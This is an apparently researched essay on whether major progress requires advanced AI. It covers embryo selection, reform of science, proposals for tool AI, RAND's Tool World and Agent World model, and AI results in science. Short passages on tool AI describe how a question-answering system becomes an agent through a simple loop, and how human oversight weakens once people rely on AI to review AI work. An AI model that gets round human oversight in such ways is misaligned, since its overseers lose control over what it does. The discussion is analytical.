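During fertility treatment, doctors often create several embryos and choose which to implant. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated how much parents could raise a child's expected IQ by choosing the embryo whose genes predict the highest IQ.

| Selection | Maximum expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 |
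| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, repeated over five generations | Less than 65 |

Choosing from 1,000 embryos instead of 10 only about doubles the gain in IQ, because each extra embryo is less likely to beat the best so far. The calculation assumes that predicted IQ varies among a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, half that of the whole population. This is generous, because 7.5 points is the spread a perfect predictor would give if simple genetic differences account for half the variation in IQ.

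Real predictors are much weaker. Karavani and colleagues estimated in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019) that selecting embryos with the technology of the time would gain about 2.5 IQ points. Companies have nevertheless begun to sell embryo screening for IQ. The Guardian reported in *US startup charging couples to 'screen embryos for IQ'* (2024) that one firm was promising gains of more than six points and charging up to $50,000 to screen 100 embryos.

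A modest rise in average IQ would greatly increase the number of people with very high IQs. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If every child gained 11.5 points, about one in 78 would, nearly ten times as many. But if only one family in a hundred took part, the number would rise by only about 8%. Even if every family took part and research sped up tenfold as a result, growth would jump only briefly, much as it would if AI did nine-tenths of all research.

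Embryo selection would also take decades to help. A child conceived in 2027 is unlikely to run a laboratory before 2060. Scientists might fit several generations of selection into a few years by growing eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells, and they have bred mice from eggs grown this way. But the resulting children would still take two decades to grow up. Selection carries other dangers, such as unforeseen effects on health, pressure on parents and a wider gap between rich and poor. But enhanced people would grow up slowly among other people, and they couldn't quickly copy themselves as an AI could.

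Some enhancement doesn't require genetics. In *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency* (2017), Feyrer, Politi and Weil estimated that adding iodine to American salt in the 1920s raised IQ by about 15 points in the most iodine-deficient quarter of the population. That is more than the gain Shulman and Bostrom estimated from selecting the best of ten embryos, but only people who lack iodine can benefit.

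Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide ban on advanced AI because they believe superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. But according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), they seem to favour building it eventually, and suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses should help the world through the transition. This plan would use enhancement to prepare for superintelligence rather than to replace it.

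The plan requires fewer enhanced people than economic growth would. A few dozen extraordinary scientists might solve a problem that had defeated everyone else, even though adding a few dozen scientists would not noticeably increase the world's research effort. But they would probably have to be much more capable than anyone alive, and choosing the best of ten embryos would not produce such people. The ban would have to last until researchers had perfected the technique and the enhanced children had grown up and done the work, which could easily take 40 years. They might also choose not to work on safety, and some might prefer to build the AI.

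### Getting more from the scientists we have

Governments could reform science without inventing anything. *Australia's Grant System Wastes Time* (Herbert, Barnett and Graves, 2013) estimated that researchers spent 550 working years on 3,727 grant applications in a single funding round, and about four-fifths of them failed.

How funders treat the scientists they choose also seems to matter. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, backs scientists for years at a time and tolerates early failure, while the US government's National Institutes of Health mostly pays for defined projects. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared the charity's scientists with similarly accomplished scientists on government grants, and found that the charity's scientists produced about twice as many papers in the most-cited 1%. The charity chooses its scientists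 very carefully, though, so the same freedom might achieve less for an average laboratory.

The potential gains from finding new talent are larger. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), Bell, Chetty and colleagues found that children of the richest 1% of parents were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half of families. They calculated that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and poorer children invented at the same rate as white men from well-off families. Talent is also wasted in low-income countries, whose International Mathematical Olympiad contestants went on to publish about a third fewer papers than equally high scorers from rich countries, according to Agarwal and Gaule's *Invisible Geniuses* (2020).

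Suppose reforms like these quadrupled worldwide research effort, which then stayed constant. In the model used earlier, with β = 3 and λ = 1, technology would double in about 45 years instead of 180. It would improve by 5.2% a year at first, but this rate would halve after six to seven years. Quadrupling is optimistic, since the extra inventors would have to leave other jobs and might have less valuable ideas than current inventors.

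Funders could change their grant rules within a few years, but a girl who gets a better science education today will not become a researcher for 15 or 20 years. The dangers are those of faster science in general, including faster work on pathogens and, unless governments restrict it, on AI.

### How much of the necessity claim survives?

The claim that transformative progress will *never* come without advanced AI is very hard to defend. Institutional reform would bring much more advanced technology generations sooner. Of the three routes, only brain emulation could supply researchers fast enough for a lasting tenfold rise in growth. That would refute the claim if emulations work and emulated people don't count as AI.

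The claim that lasting explosive growth before 2100 requires advanced AI is less certain. Schons's dates for a human emulation range from the late 2040s to nearly 2100, and emulations would then have to become cheap and able to learn. The claim could be wrong, but there is good reason to doubt the alternatives.

The claim that major technological progress requires advanced AI is strongest for the next 25 years. By the end of that period, any enhanced children would have barely started their careers, and human brain emulation would be new at best. Institutional reform couldn't quadruple research effort overnight, but even if it did, technology would be about 70% better in 25 years, compared with 25% better if effort stayed as it is. That would be a large gain, and some patients would get treatments that would otherwise have come too late, but it would fall well short of a second Industrial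 Revolution.

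## How much of the benefit could tool AI deliver?

Firms already sell tool AI, so it does not require a new generation of researchers or a map of the brain. Its supporters want to develop it much further, and they argue that systems limited to bounded tasks, or that answer questions but never act, could provide nearly everything people want from advanced AI with much less danger of people losing control. How far this is true depends on how much work such systems could take over while people stayed in charge.

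### Many narrow systems

One way to avoid general AI is to build a separate system for every job. *A song for a better future with AI* describes a 2023 argument for this approach, which starts from the fact that people want specific benefits, such as a cure for a disease or a self-driving car. A specialised machine could in principle supply each of these. Cars, aircraft and washing machines are all specialised, and together they would have astonished anyone from the seventeenth century. Specialised AI also looks safer. A program like AlphaFold doesn't need a picture of the world that includes itself, so it has no reason to seek power or to stop people from switching it off.

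Hundreds of separate systems might cost more than one general system, and they could never match a superintelligence that people could trust. A more serious difficulty is connecting the systems' results. Suppose a laboratory has one program that picks proteins for a drug to target, another that designs molecules and a third that predicts side effects. Someone still has to notice that an odd side effect points to a different protein, and restart from there. This takes some knowledge of every stage, which narrow systems lack. A scientist can supply it, but then the project moves only as fast as the scientist does. A general AI system could supply it too, but the proposal is meant to avoid building one.

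*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes comprehensive AI services, a collection of systems that each do a particular kind of task, such as translating documents or designing machine parts. Some of these services develop new ones. If no existing system could connect side effects with proteins, for example, a development service would build one that could. The collection could eventually do every task that people do, and do it better, without any single system needing general ability or goals of its own.

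Drexler's model also changes Good's story of the intelligence explosion. Drexler points out that AI research, like any other research, consists of tasks. Bounded systems could take over proposing designs, training them and testing the results, and AI would then improve at an accelerating rate without any machine trying to improve itself. People would choose the goals and monitor the products from outside the research loop, so their oversight wouldn't have to slow down each step.

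Drexler acknowledges that the services could help criminals or help someone build a dangerous agent, and he thinks researchers need to study further how to stop a combination of services from behaving like an agent. It is also unclear whether his proposal still counts as tool AI, because the services together would match people at most intellectual work and would differ from advanced AI only in relying on human direction. If people withdrew from day-to-day research, the system would look much like Karnofsky's PASTA, which automates science without needing people at every stage. Drexler's services could probably deliver more of the benefit than any other form of tool AI, but largely because they would need people the least.

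### General systems that do not act

The physicist Anthony Aguirre would allow more generality in a single system. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and high intelligence. An auction program that bids by itself is autonomous but neither general nor especially intelligent, so it causes few problems. With careful management, Aguirre would permit a highly intelligent system that answered questions on any subject but took no action, since it would have only two of the three properties. He would forbid any system with all three.

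He would also require the developers of a partly autonomous system to state the probability that it would exceed its limits and to justify that estimate, as engineers do for other machines that could kill people. Ideally, they would prove mathematically that, for example, a person could always switch the system off. Today, programmers can prove only simple properties of quite short programs.

Aguirre thinks the world "may lose surprisingly little" by stopping at tool AI, because it already has millions of talented people who could use better tools. He accepts that curing every disease would take longer, and considers this a real drawback. But he says tool AI is probably manageable only while it stays about as powerful as the best systems available when he wrote. This is in tension with his optimism about the benefits, because better tools would reduce what the world loses by forgoing AGI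 but would also be harder to manage.

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his co-authors proposed a more specific design called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain the available data. Another would use those theories to answer questions and give each answer a probability, which would reflect the uncertainty when several theories fit equally well. The system would be designed to explain the world without acting to change it. Researchers could ask it which hypothesis best explained their results, or which experiment would tell them most. Bengio and his co-authors would also use it as a guardrail, to estimate whether an AI agent's proposed action was likely to do harm.

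A programmer can easily turn a system that answers questions well into an agent by writing a loop that prompts the system for the next step toward a goal, carries out the answer, reports the result and repeats. The loop acts in the world over many steps, even though the system itself only answers questions. Aguirre's proposal has a similar weakness. He suggests combining several limited components into a general, highly capable whole under strict human control, but removing the people would leave something close to the system he wants to forbid.

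Developers could refuse to build such loops, and governments could ban them. But the protection would then depend on rules about how people use AI, which someone could break without inventing anything. AI companies also have commercial reasons to offer agents.

### Tool World and Agent World

In *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025), of the US research organisation RAND, tried to estimate the economic cost of restricting AI to tools. The study compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI systems can do people's jobs, and firms can run as many copies as they can afford.

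Output in Tool World is

Y = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

where K is the stock of machines and buildings, A is the level of technology and H is the number of human workers. AI tools do not appear in this equation. They affect output only through research, where they make each human researcher between 1.1 and 1.9 times as productive. Output in Agent World is

Y = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ωN))^0.65

where N is the number of AI agents and ω (omega) is the number of human workers that each can replace, from 1 to 10. An agent that does research is worth between 1 and 20 human researchers.

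In Sytsma's model, agents need computing power, and firms spend between 0.3% and 10% of output on it. Its price falls by 15% a year. Starting in some year between 2026 and 2030, falling prices also increase the number of agents that each unit of computing power supports. This roughly represents agents helping to make more agents. Output can therefore buy workers and researchers, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's model. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, each time drawing the uncertain numbers at random from their ranges.

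| Scenario | Average growth a year | Median growth a year | Average output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World, and the median gap is 2.6 points. In about 2% of runs, Agent World grows slightly more slowly because agents are too few and too inefficient to help much.

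Sytsma reports that Agent World ends up about 3.6 times as large as Tool World after 20 years, but the average growth gap of 3.8 points compounds to a ratio of only about 2.1. An economy that grows by 5.8% a year is 3.1 times as large after 20 years, and one that grows by 2% is 1.5 times as large. The reported figure is higher because it is an average of the ratios in separate runs, and a few extreme runs pull it up. For example, if nine runs had a gap of 2 points and a tenth had a gap of 20, the average gap would still be 3.8 points, but Agent World would end up 1.5 times as large in each of the nine and 36 times as large in the tenth, for an average of about 5. The ratio at the median growth rates, about 1.7, is a better guide to a typical run.

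### How much of the gap comes from the assumptions?

Sytsma acknowledges that Agent World's faster growth is unsurprising, because he defines Tool World as an economy whose growth is limited by the human population. In such models, long-run growth depends on how fast research effort grows. AI tools that make every researcher 1.5 times as productive, and then never improve, therefore raise the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate.

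The definition of Agent World has the opposite effect. Once agents greatly outnumber people, doubling the machines and the agents doubles output. This means α equals 1 in Erdil and Besiroglu's condition for accelerating growth, α + λ/β > 1, so any positive return on research is enough to meet it. The possibility of explosive growth is therefore built into the simulations, which estimate only how much of the acceleration would arrive by 2045.

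That timing depends on numbers that nobody knows. The most influential is how many agents a given amount of computing power can run. Its range spans a factor of a thousand, and Sytsma labels it "highly speculative". He also assumes that agents are safe, that they can replace people in any job, and that each comes with the robots it needs for physical work. In his model, ideas get harder to find more slowly than Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply, which makes adding many researchers more valuable.

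The assumptions about Tool World matter as much, and they look pessimistic. One is that an accountant or programmer who works faster with AI adds nothing directly to output. Another is that even in 2045, after two decades of development, no tool can double a researcher's productivity.

Other forecasts allow for larger gains without AI replacing most workers. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) includes a 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. The bank expected AI to complement 63% of US jobs and replace 7%, which is much closer to Tool World than to Agent World. If that boost lasted for 20 years, output would be about a third larger than without AI, compared with 3% larger in Tool World.

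A paper from the Anthropic Institute by Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) gives an even wider range. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030. In the most extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year even though people still do more than half of today's intellectual work. That rate might last only while machines are taking over new tasks. In a survey by Tetlock and co-authors (2026), the median respondent in every group, from academic economists to employees of AI companies, expected annual growth of only 2.5%, about half a percentage point above the usual medium-run forecasts.

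In Sytsma's simulations, agents add little to growth in runs where they make up less than a quarter of researchers, and a great deal where they make up more than nine-tenths. Different parts of the study give the gap in annual growth by 2045 as more than 15, 25 or 30 percentage points. He suggests that cautious, partial use of agents might capture only a fraction of the gains. But the simulations do not vary partial use as a policy. Agents dominate research in the runs where randomly drawn values make them cheap and plentiful, which would also speed up growth.

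Finally, Sytsma calculates how much the safety of Tool World would have to be worth to make up for the lost output. He puts it at 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's output counting only the period to 2045, and 2.4 to 7.7 times if the difference in growth continues afterwards. The lower figures are for a planner who strongly dislikes risk and so gives little weight to the few runs with enormous growth. Even for the least risk-averse planner in the study, a 10% chance of agents destroying the whole economy at the outset would cancel the gain to 2045. Sytsma calls the threshold "relatively modest". He also finds that in the median run, bringing the take-off of agents forward by a year is worth about 60% of a year's output, which gives developers a strong reason to hurry.

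### Growth during a pause and after it

*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project also known as Plan A, recommends that the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence until 2040, yet it gives much larger growth figures. In its economic model, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year. In *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, describes a yearly payment to each citizen that rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

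The world still builds advanced AI in this scenario. According to Semafor, it first pauses frontier training for a couple of years. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger systems under a limit that the two governments raise together, and by the mid-2030s these systems match the best human experts. Up to billions of them then do research and most office work from inside guarded data centres, causing the double-digit and triple-digit growth. Plan A therefore argues for waiting to build advanced AI until people can control it. Its growth figures support the sufficiency claim, but they are not evidence that tool AI could produce the same growth.

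Only the growth during the pause is relevant to what the world could achieve without more advanced systems, and forecasts of that growth are much lower. Semafor's columnist expects existing AI to support years of innovation and growth if firms build enough data centres. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks AI frozen at its present abilities would still bring a change on the scale of the internet over 20 years. The internet changed how billions of people live, but it came nowhere near raising growth tenfold. Even Kokotajlo's estimate may be too high for an economy that kept only tools, because a freeze would leave today's agents in use.

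### How much work can people leave to their tools?

All these proposals keep people in charge, so people can become the bottleneck. The growth model from earlier sections shows how much this matters. Suppose the number of human researchers stays constant and a typical project now takes one of them a working year, or 2,000 hours. AI tools reduce the human time each project needs, so the same people can complete more of them. With β = 3, λ = 1 and technology now improving by 1.3% a year, the results after 20 years are as follows.

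| What AI tools do | Human time per project in year 20 | Technology in year 20 (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,000 hours | 1.2 |
| Make researchers 1.9 times as productive (the most that Tool World allows) | About 1,050 hours | 1.35 |
| Halve human time every ten years | 500 hours | 1.4 |
| Cut human time to a tenth at once | 200 hours | 2.1 |
| Keep technology improving by 13% a year | 8 minutes | 12 |

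If tools cut human time to a tenth, people would still have 200 hours for each project, enough to choose the question, follow the reasoning and check the important results. Over 20 years, technology would double instead of improving by a fifth. Once firms had added machinery to match, output per person would be a little more than twice what it would have been without the tools. RAND's average growth gap compounds to a difference of about the same size, but the gain from tools would not require agents.

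The assumption behind that row is optimistic because the tools would have to take over nine-tenths of research immediately, including laboratory work. Researchers would probably spend the remaining hours on the hardest parts, such as noticing how a result in one field bears on another.

In the last row, where growth stays ten times higher, people contribute almost nothing. Someone with eight minutes to review a year's worth of research could read a summary and approve it, but could not tell whether the research was right. Even with a hundred times as many supervisors, each project would get only about 13 hours of review. Supervisors could ask other AI systems to check the work, and Drexler expects AI to help with monitoring. But people would then be relying on AI to judge work done by AI, and it would be hard to call the system a tool.

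## What have narrow and general AI systems contributed to science so far?

Narrow AI systems have made major contributions to science since about 2020. General systems, language models that can work on almost any subject and often for hours on their own, began to produce research of comparable interest only in 2026. None of these systems clearly matches people across most intellectual work, so their results are evidence about steps towards advanced AI rather than about advanced AI itself.

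| Case | Type of system | What people did | Result | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Narrow | Supplied decades of measured protein shapes | Predicted shapes for over 200 million proteins | A blind contest, then laboratories worldwide |
| Weather models | Narrow | Supplied decades of weather records | Faster and usually more accurate forecasts | The weather itself, every day |
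| Rentosertib, a lung drug | Several narrow systems | Made and tested the drug | Better breathing in a small trial | Randomised trial and peer review |
| Epoch AI's Erdős test | General | Chose the problems | 2 of 68 solved, or 5 with extra attempts | Proofs that a computer can check |
| OpenAI's October mathematics | General | Posed about 4,000 problems | 722 manuscripts | Computer-checkable proofs for about 42% of main results |
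| Anthropic's enzyme system | General | Set the goal and ran the laboratory work | A genetic pattern with no known function | No peer review at its announcement |

### Narrow systems

AlphaFold solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape, which biologists had worked on for half a century. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on roughly 170,000 measured shapes to predict a protein's shape from its chain alone. In a 2020 contest whose organisers withheld the answers, its typical error was smaller than the width of a carbon atom, according to *Highly Accurate Protein Structure Prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper and colleagues, 2021). Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in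 Chemistry.

AlphaFold 2's effect on later research is hard to measure. A 2025 analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, found that scientists who used it submitted over 40% more new experimental protein structures. This suggests that the predictions helped experimenters more than they replaced them. But the estimate, which Google DeepMind has publicised, may be too high if the most ambitious laboratories adopted AlphaFold first and would have submitted more anyway. Laboratories also still have to check the predictions. Terwilliger and colleagues reported in *AlphaFold Predictions Are Valuable Hypotheses* (2023) that about 10% of the most confident ones had very substantial errors.

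AlphaFold has also helped biologists search for related proteins by shape. They usually look for relatives of a known enzyme by comparing sequences, but related proteins can keep a similar shape long after their sequences have diverged. According to the Innovative Genomics Institute, AlphaFold 2's structures, combined with older software, helped Jennifer Doudna's laboratory find unknown members of Cas13, a family of enzymes related to the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Doudna's team has since used AI to design a new enzyme that can bind and cut DNA, according to Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena*.

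AI has changed weather forecasting almost as much. Conventional forecasts calculate the physics of the atmosphere on a supercomputer, whereas Google DeepMind's GraphCast learned from 39 years of past weather. In *Learning Skillful Medium-Range Global Weather Forecasting* (2023), Lam and colleagues report that GraphCast produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute and beat the leading conventional system on 90% of 1,380 measures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs that conventional system, has issued forecasts from its own AI model since February 2025. But in *Numerical Models Outperform AI Weather Forecasts of Record-Breaking Extremes* (2025), Zhang and colleagues found that physics-based models still do better on record-breaking heat, cold and wind, the events about which past weather data contains the least information.

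Predicting protein shapes and weather suits narrow AI unusually well because both fields have decades of careful measurements to learn from and a quick way to check predictions. Arguing from AlphaFold to a cure for every disease requires assuming that other problems share these features, and many do not. Dementia research, for example, has no database of successful treatments comparable to the roughly 170,000 known protein structures used to train AlphaFold.

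Drugs are a harder test. The AI-assisted drug furthest along in development is probably zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill whose designers combined machine learning with simulations of molecular physics. Its developer, Takeda, announced in December 2025 that the drug had beaten a placebo in two phase 3 trials, the large trials that usually come before approval. The trials enrolled about 1,800 patients in all, and more than half of those who took the drug saw their psoriasis improve by at least 90%. AI helped design the molecule but did not contribute the basic idea, since an approved drug already worked by blocking the same protein.

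AI had a larger part in rentosertib, because it helped choose both the protein to block and the molecule to block it with. Insilico Medicine developed the drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. In *A Generative AI-Discovered TNIK Inhibitor for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), Xu and colleagues describe a 12-week trial with 71 patients in China, which mainly tested safety. On average, the 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out 98 millilitres more at the end than at the start, and the 17 on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. These averages are very uncertain because the groups were small. The 95% confidence intervals ran from a gain of 11 millilitres to a gain of 186 for the drug, and from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76 for the placebo. The result justifies a larger trial but does not establish that the drug works.

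### General systems and the Erdős problems

General systems have gone furthest in mathematics, where research needs no laboratory. An early claim of success was wrong. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had found the answers in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*).

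Within a year, general models were producing new proofs, and Bloom was helping the research group Epoch AI test them. He chose 68 unsolved conjectures he considered important and difficult. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A solution counted only if the model wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

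Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, which raised the number of solved conjectures to five. Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four. It solved the other three in only some attempts, and all 172 attempts at the remaining conjectures failed. Repetition therefore helped a little, but running many more identical copies would not have solved proportionally more problems. No successful attempt cost more than $1,400, but with failures included, the cost was about $44,000 per solution.

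Other attempts soon solved more of the 68 problems, bringing the total to 17 by 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so roughly one in eleven led to something OpenAI thought worth publishing. OpenAI did not release the failures, so it is hard to tell what kinds of problem the model could not solve. The company said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, and that the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. In Engadget's *OpenAI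 just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises people to treat such claims as unverified until others can run the model.

Some of the results would be extraordinary if they hold up. The Riemann hypothesis, which is connected with prime numbers, is the conjecture that all the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function have a real part of 1/2. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI claims a proof that none has a real part above 7/8. This falls well short of the hypothesis, but earlier proofs had ruled out only a region that becomes thinner and thinner. Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich as saying that a person who had done this would receive "an instant Fields Medal".

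Checking the results takes much longer than three hours. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports that OpenAI withdrew the three because a sign error in one undermined the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others. By late November, about 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), compared with 127 of the 372, or 34%, in the Hindustan Times count at the time of release. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, thought only seven relevant and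 found only one with a Lean proof.

Even when a Lean proof is flawless, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Other mathematicians also need to understand a proof before they can build on it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the solution to one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, experts who can read them will be in short supply.

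Experts also question how much of this work the AI systems did themselves. They told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results in an earlier OpenAI release, from August, used recent ideas from other mathematicians without proper citation. In September, OpenAI announced that a model had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. The proof took 88 hours, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the same problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

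### An enzyme system and a dispute over credit

A similar dispute surrounds a biology discovery that Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents running Anthropic's model Claude searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and picked 20 to examine more closely. In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed a row of repeated DNA beside two genes. The pattern resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

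Standard software sorts sequences by features that researchers specify in advance, so it misses oddities that nobody thought to look for. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, says that the agents' transcripts show Claude found the repeats by reading the DNA directly and recognising that they were unusual. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that the company's scientists gave "only high-level direction". The scientists also ran all the laboratory experiments. Nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does.

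A scientist at the University of Copenhagen disputes that Claude made the discovery independently. He told the New York Times that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched the team's work (reprinted in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). The team says it had studied the system for four years. The transcripts can show what Claude did during the search, but not everything it had learned before. If the team's conversations with Claude were in its training data, Claude might have recognised the pattern partly from the team's descriptions. Outsiders can't rule this out without access to the training data.

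Other biologists were also close to finding this system. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* reports that a 2021 paper had already described the enzyme in one of these viruses, along with a stretch of non-coding DNA beside it. Anthropic then recognised the repeats, connected them with the second gene and proposed that the three parts form a family. A Stanford team independently described a comparable but distinct system. Biologists would therefore probably have found this system without Claude, perhaps soon. The case is evidence that AI has an advantage, but only weak evidence that AI is necessary.

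### Did generality make the difference?

In mathematics, specialised systems succeeded before general ones. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, after people had translated the problems into formal language. A year later, general language models reached gold-medal standard working in ordinary English. They have since progressed to research-level problems that no narrow system had solved.

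This is good evidence that general systems can do things narrow ones have not done, but weaker evidence that narrow ones could not do them. Companies have spent far more on general models than on mathematics programs, and Epoch AI's results so far include no narrow system. The general models also worked on bounded tasks, since people posed the problems and a computer could check many of the answers. Someone who wanted to rely on tool AI might therefore allow this use of a general model and forbid others, although "tool" is a loose description of a model that works alone for 88 hours.

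### Why the discoveries have not yet changed much else

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. His predicted gains included preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious disease, eliminating most cancer and possibly doubling the human lifespan. Two years later Joel Thayer, a policy adviser at the America First Policy Institute, wrote in Townhall that Americans were entitled to ask which diseases AI had cured.

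It is too early to refute Amodei's forecast, because its 5 to 10 years begin only when "powerful AI" arrives. He described this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. He thought it could come as early as 2026, in which case the forecast period would end between 2031 and 2036. The enzyme system is the kind of basic discovery he expected to become more common, but a genetic pattern with no known function is a long way from a treatment. Amodei called the finding "preliminary" when he described it to the UN Security Council.

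Clinical trials are one reason to expect a long gap between discoveries and cures. In a 2021 study by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years from first trial to approval, and only 7.9% of the drugs that entered trials succeeded. At that pace, a successful drug that entered its first trial in October 2024, when Amodei's essay appeared, would be approved in spring 2035, however quickly it had been designed.

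AI could still help by choosing better drugs to test. If twice as many succeeded, the same number of trials would yield twice as many treatments, even if trials were no faster. Early results are mixed. *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80–90% of AI-discovered drugs passed phase 1, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the usual rate. But only about 40% passed phase 2, where a drug must begin to show that it works. This is close to the historical average, though the sample was small.

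Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. This has some mathematical support, since the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect. A drug that works twice as well can be tested with about a quarter as many patients. But doctors would still have to wait to learn whether patients live longer or develop late side effects.

AI's gains also shrink between writing software and releasing it, even though software needs no clinical trials. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. If AI sped up only coding, these figures would be consistent with coding taking a little over a third of the time behind each release. People still have to decide what to build and whether it is ready. Downloads also depend on users, who may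 not want another program.

Some of the new mathematics has the same problem. One of the October manuscripts claims a method for multiplying large tables of numbers in fewer steps, and AI systems spend much of their computing power on this operation. But according to a summary quoted in *New Math from OpenAI* (TheZvi, 2026), nobody has yet found a case in which the method is faster in practice.

Uptake varies widely between fields. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged the use of AI, up from 4% in April, but only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution. Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, complained in Mint that his own bank still had no chatbot that could sort out a funds transfer without him demanding to speak to a person. Noahpinion, an economics blog, argues that a new technology usually adds little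 to productivity until it is useful enough to adopt, then adds a lot quickly. If so, the small effects so far are a poor basis for predicting the next decade.

The successes are also a poor guide to the next few decades. AlphaFold 2 has been in use for about five years, and general systems have produced important new proofs for less than one. Narrow systems may run out of problems with plentiful data and clear answers, and general systems may be much less useful where a computer cannot check their work. Phase 2 success rates for drugs proposed by AI could provide better evidence within a few years, because they depend on whether the drugs help patients and not just on how quickly AI can propose them.

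## Does the argument that advanced AI is dangerous depend on progress needing it?

The best-known argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe is about how capable machines would behave if they pursued goals nobody intended, a problem called misalignment. The predicted behavior is the same whether people build the machines to cure diseases or to win at chess. Progress matters mainly because people are more likely to build such machines if they expect to gain from them. Some other arguments about AI and the future depend more on economic change.

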